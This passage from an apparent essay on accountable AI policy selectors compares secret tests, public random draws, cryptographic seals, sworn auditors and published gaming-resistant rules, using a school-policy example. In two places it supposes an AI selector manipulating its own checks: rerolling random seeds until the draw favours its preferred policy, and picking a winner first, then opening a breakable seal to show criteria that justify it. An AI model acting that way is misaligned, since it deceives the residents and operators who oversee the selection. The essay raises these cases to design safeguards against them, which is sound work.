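Lobbies can learn more about the selector's test from each decision. Suppose a lobby can think of 64 tests the selector might be using, and each menu contains eight proposals. The lobby works out which proposal would win under each test, then discards every test that would have picked a different winner. If the tests divide evenly among the proposals, eight remain after the first selection and one after the second. Real menus won't divide the tests so evenly, but the lobby can narrow them down faster by submitting proposals that different tests would rank differently.

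Operators can slow attempts to infer the criteria by announcing only the winner. Eight proposals have eight possible winners but 40,320 possible rankings, so a full ranking may reveal far more about the criteria. But losing proposers would know less about why they lost if only the winner were announced. Explaining each decision privately wouldn't solve the problem either. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that people who examine the decisions about themselves can often work out how a system treats others.

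The operators could also change the test every year, the way an exam board writes new questions. This works only if each new test measures the goal as well as the old one did. An exam board can write thousands of questions on the same syllabus, but there are probably only a few good measures of learning, and a lobby will soon have seen them all. Changing the weights each year would be worse, because it would change how much the government is willing to spend on children's learning just to confuse proposers.

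### Tests drawn at random from a public list

The operators could instead publish several tests and use one chosen at random. For school policy, the list might contain exam pass rates, an independent reading test, a maths test, inspectors' judgements of pupils' work, and the share of pupils who stay in education. After the deadline for proposals, a public draw would pick one of the five, and the selector would rank the proposals by it.

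Residents can examine every test before the selector uses it and campaign to remove pass rates from the list. Proposers know the list too, but they can't tell which test to prepare for.

Whether a draw works better than using all five tests depends on how far a proposer can inflate a score. Suppose proposal A scores 6 on every test without inflation. Proposal B would score 4 on each, but its author can inflate one score.

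| B's inflated score | If the selector averages all five tests | If it draws one test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A wins, by 6 to 5 | B wins one time in five |
| 19 | B wins, by 7 to 6 | B wins one time in five |

The draw limits the damage from an extremely inflated score, but it gives B a chance even when the average would have rejected it. The median of the five scores would be better than either the draw or the average, since B's median stays at 4 unless its author inflates at least three scores. A draw is therefore most useful when running every test would be too expensive, for instance if each one requires months of expert work.

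B's author can get around the draw by submitting five versions of the policy, each inflating a different score, so that one of them will win whichever test is drawn. To prevent this, the operators would have to limit each proposer to one policy and watch for proposers whose friends submit the other versions.

Proposers can't predict the next draw from past ones, but they can keep trying. If B has a one-in-five chance each year, its chance of winning at least once in five years is 67%. Random police patrols deter speeding because drivers who are caught are fined, but a proposer who loses faces no penalty. If the operators can prove that someone inflated a score, they could bar that person from the next few rounds.

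Residents also need to know that the draw was not rigged. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator can use a computer to repeat a random choice thousands of times in minutes until it gives the result they want. They cite an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the system that ran the draw and used it to buy winning tickets. They propose calculating every random choice from a single starting number, called a seed, and combining several sources for the seed so that no interested party controls it.

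A selector's operators could publish the rule that turns a seed into a choice of test, then produce the seed by drawing numbered balls in public after the deadline. The AI should have no part in this, because it could keep generating seeds until the test favoured the policy it already preferred.

### Criteria sealed before proposals arrive

A third design keeps the criteria secret while people write their proposals, then reveals them in a way that proves nobody has changed them. It relies on a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. For the school policy, it would work as follows:

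1. The operators write the complete criteria into a file.
2. They combine the file with a secret random key, calculate a short string of characters from the two, and publish the string. This string is the commitment.
3. Proposers submit their policies, and the selector chooses one.
4. The operators publish the file and the key. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it produces the same string.

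A good commitment is both hiding, meaning nobody can work out the file from the string, and binding, meaning the operators can't find a different file and key that produce the same string. Hiding requires the random key. Without it, a proposer who knew that the file contained two weights in whole percentages could calculate the string for all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

After the decision, residents can verify that the operators fixed the criteria before they saw the proposals and that A won under those criteria. An official could no longer raise the weight on cost because a friend had submitted a cheap policy. But sealing the criteria doesn't improve them. Kroll and colleagues stress that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it good policy. If the file defines learning as exam passes, the selector will follow the sealed criteria and choose C over A, and parents will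 find out why only afterward.

The operators might also refuse to open the seal, or turn out to have sealed something meaningless. Everyone would then know that they had misbehaved, but not what they were hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about what was hidden. For a selector, the law could also declare a selection void if the seal doesn't open.

The sealed file has to contain everything that affects the choice. For an AI, this means the model itself, its instructions and any random numbers it uses, because outsiders couldn't reproduce the result from a written description of the criteria. This makes the design much weaker over repeated rounds. Once the operators unseal the file, proposers can test next year's drafts on the same model, so the criteria stay secret for only one round unless the operators change them.

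A zero-knowledge proof can show that a sealed rule gives a particular result for particular inputs, without ever revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar methods to court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their secret actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent.

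With such proofs, parents could verify that the same hidden rule chose this year's policy and last year's. They still wouldn't know that the rule counted exam passes, though proposers could learn about the rule from which policies won. The calculations can also be inefficient, especially for a large AI model.

### Why a seal can't be unbreakable in both directions

No commitment can be both unbreakably hiding and unbreakably binding, as a small example shows. Suppose the operators want to seal a weight of 7 out of 10 for pass rates. They choose a secret key from 0 to 10, say 4, and calculate 2⁷ × 3⁴ = 10,368. They divide the result by 23 and publish the remainder, 18.

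However, 2³ × 3¹⁰ = 472,392 also leaves a remainder of 18, so the operators could later claim that the weight was 3 and the key was 10. Each weight from 0 to 10 has exactly one key that gives 18, so no amount of computing can reveal the weight from the 18 alone. This makes the seal unbreakably hiding, but it also lets anyone who can find the key for a different weight claim to have sealed that weight.

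The operators can fix this by publishing a second number, the remainder when they divide 2⁴ by 23, which is 16. A key of 10 would have given 12, and no other key between 0 and 10 gives 16. So the key must be 4 and the weight 7, which makes the seal unbreakably binding. But a proposer can try all eleven keys, find the one that gives 16, and use it to read the weight.

Real commitments use numbers far too large for anyone to try every key, but the same trade-off applies. If the published string fits every possible file, whoever published it could use enough computing power to find another file and switch to it. If the string fits only one file, anyone with enough computing power can find that file. So secrecy, the protection against switching, or both must rely on a calculation that is too hard for anyone to carry out.

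For a very capable AI selector, binding should be the unbreakable property. Otherwise, the AI might choose a policy first, then find criteria that justify the choice and open the seal to show those criteria. This would look exactly like an honest selection. Unbreakable binding prevents this, however capable the AI is.

The criteria then stay secret only if a calculation is too hard to do, so a proposer with a powerful enough AI might read them early. This is the smaller risk, because the criteria have to stay secret only until the deadline for proposals, perhaps a few months. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* makes the opposite choice, keeping government records and secret rules hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. That seems sensible for surveillance, where a secret may have to last for decades.

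### How the cryptographic findings of 2026 affect seals

AI has recently made it harder to say which calculations are too difficult to carry out. In December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards published by the American standards agency NIST, because those standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

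The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't name an affected algorithm. Outsiders therefore can't tell which kinds of commitment are now weaker. The seal in the example belongs to an older family that a large quantum computer would break anyway. A selector's operators would do better to base their seal on the mathematics behind the new standards.

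Even a cryptographic scheme designed to resist quantum computers may not resist attacks found with AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme of this kind. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use.

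*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods for the December findings. A few organisations therefore know of weaknesses in cryptography that others still rely on. If one of these organisations supplied the AI selector, it might be able to change a seal that everyone else thought was fixed, which is a further reason to insist on unbreakable binding. If one helped a proposer, it might be able to read the criteria early. The operators can reduce the risk of early reading by sealing the criteria shortly before the deadline, although whoever wrote the criteria could still leak them.

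A government could also avoid relying on difficult calculations by putting identical paper copies of the criteria in envelopes, keeping one and giving the others to the opposition and a court. No custodian could change the criteria without the others noticing, but any of the three could open its envelope early. For an AI model, each custodian could keep a copy on a disk instead.

### Full access for sworn auditors

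The operators could disclose the criteria to auditors but not to the public. In this design, a small panel independent of the operators and the proposers swears to keep the criteria secret. It receives the AI model, its instructions, every proposal and the records of past selections. The panel reruns those selections, changes one feature of a proposal at a time, and tests the selector on school programmes with known results. It then publishes the error rates and its overall verdict. Members may not write proposals or advise proposers for several years afterwards.

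The panel could discover that "learning" means exam passes and tell the operators to fix this before the selector chose a policy like C. Full access matters because, as Kroll and colleagues explain, testing a system only from the outside is the weakest way to understand it. Someone who can see inside can choose more revealing tests.

Even with access to the code, the panel could still miss serious flaws. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in internet security software, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Code is even less informative when a system has learned its rule from data, so the panel would then have to rely heavily on experiments.

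Residents can check the panel's members and its published report, but otherwise have to trust it. Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors can have interests of their own, and recommend paying attention to who funds them. They add that evaluating such a system may require expertise in both data science and the subject of the decision. A panel for school policy would need machine learning experts and education experts, and some of the education experts probably work for organisations that submit proposals.

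Each auditor is also someone a proposer could hire or bribe. A larger panel might find more faults, but it would also be more likely to leak the criteria. If each auditor has a 2% chance of leaking them in any given year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 26% with three auditors and 64% with ten. Letting rival parties appoint one auditor each would make a cover-up harder, but each auditor would then have ties to a party that wanted to know the weights.

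The panel may also become less critical over time. Auditors who approved the criteria last year will be reluctant to condemn them this year, especially if the selector has already followed their advice and imposed a bad policy. Replacing the auditors regularly would help, but more people would then know the secret criteria.

### Full publication of a strategy-robust rule

The operators could also use a strategy-robust rule, which gives less weight to features that are easy to fake, and publish everything before anyone writes a proposal. In the earlier school example, such a rule relied mostly on an independent reading test, and A scored 6.00 to B's 5.01 even though B's author knew the weights.

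Residents can check the whole rule and calculate the scores themselves. Proposers can still exploit it, but its designers have accounted for that. In the Kenyan experiment, rules designed this way avoided more than half of the accuracy loss that disclosure otherwise caused.

Over repeated rounds, this design has a clear advantage because past decisions reveal nothing new about the criteria. Its weakness is that gaming gets easier with practice. Suppose publishers learn to drill pupils in the reading test's usual questions, so that faking a better reading score becomes five times as easy. In the linear model, B's score then rises from 5.01 to 8.25, and B beats A. The operators would have to reassess how easy each measure is to fake before each round, and look for a new measure once drilling had made the old one unreliable.

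The rule also has to be fairly simple. The Kenyan rules used three features, and residents could check a school rule of that size. If the selector is a large AI model that judges each proposal as a whole, publishing the complete rule means publishing the model. Few residents could check it, but any proposer with enough computing power could search it for weaknesses. A government that wants full publication may have to give up much of the judgement that made an AI attractive.

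### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | What residents can check | What proposers can exploit | What happens over repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goals, secret tests | The goal, factors and weights | Guesses about the test | Past winners reveal the test unless the operators can replace it |
| Tests drawn from a public list | Every test, and the draw | An easily inflated test, or several versions of one policy | Past draws reveal nothing, but a lobby can keep trying |
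| Sealed criteria | The criteria, after the decision, and that nobody changed them | A leak or a weak seal | Opening the seal reveals next year's criteria unless they change |
| Sworn auditors | The auditors' identities and report | A leak from an auditor | More people learn the secret, and auditors may become less critical |
| Published strategy-robust rule | Everything | Features that are easier to fake than the operators thought | Nothing is left to leak, but faking gets easier |

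Some of these designs make up for each other's weaknesses. With sealing alone, parents discover a bad criterion too late, but auditors could examine the file before the operators seal it. The public list could include only tests that auditors have tried and failed to game. Operators who publish a strategy-robust rule could still choose at random which of a proposal's figures to check.

A seal would also help auditors. Kroll and colleagues report that American election officials have often replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates to get new features or corrections. A selector's operators might do the same after an audit, with or without bad intentions. If the auditors publish a commitment to the version they examined, the operators can later prove that the same version chose the policy.
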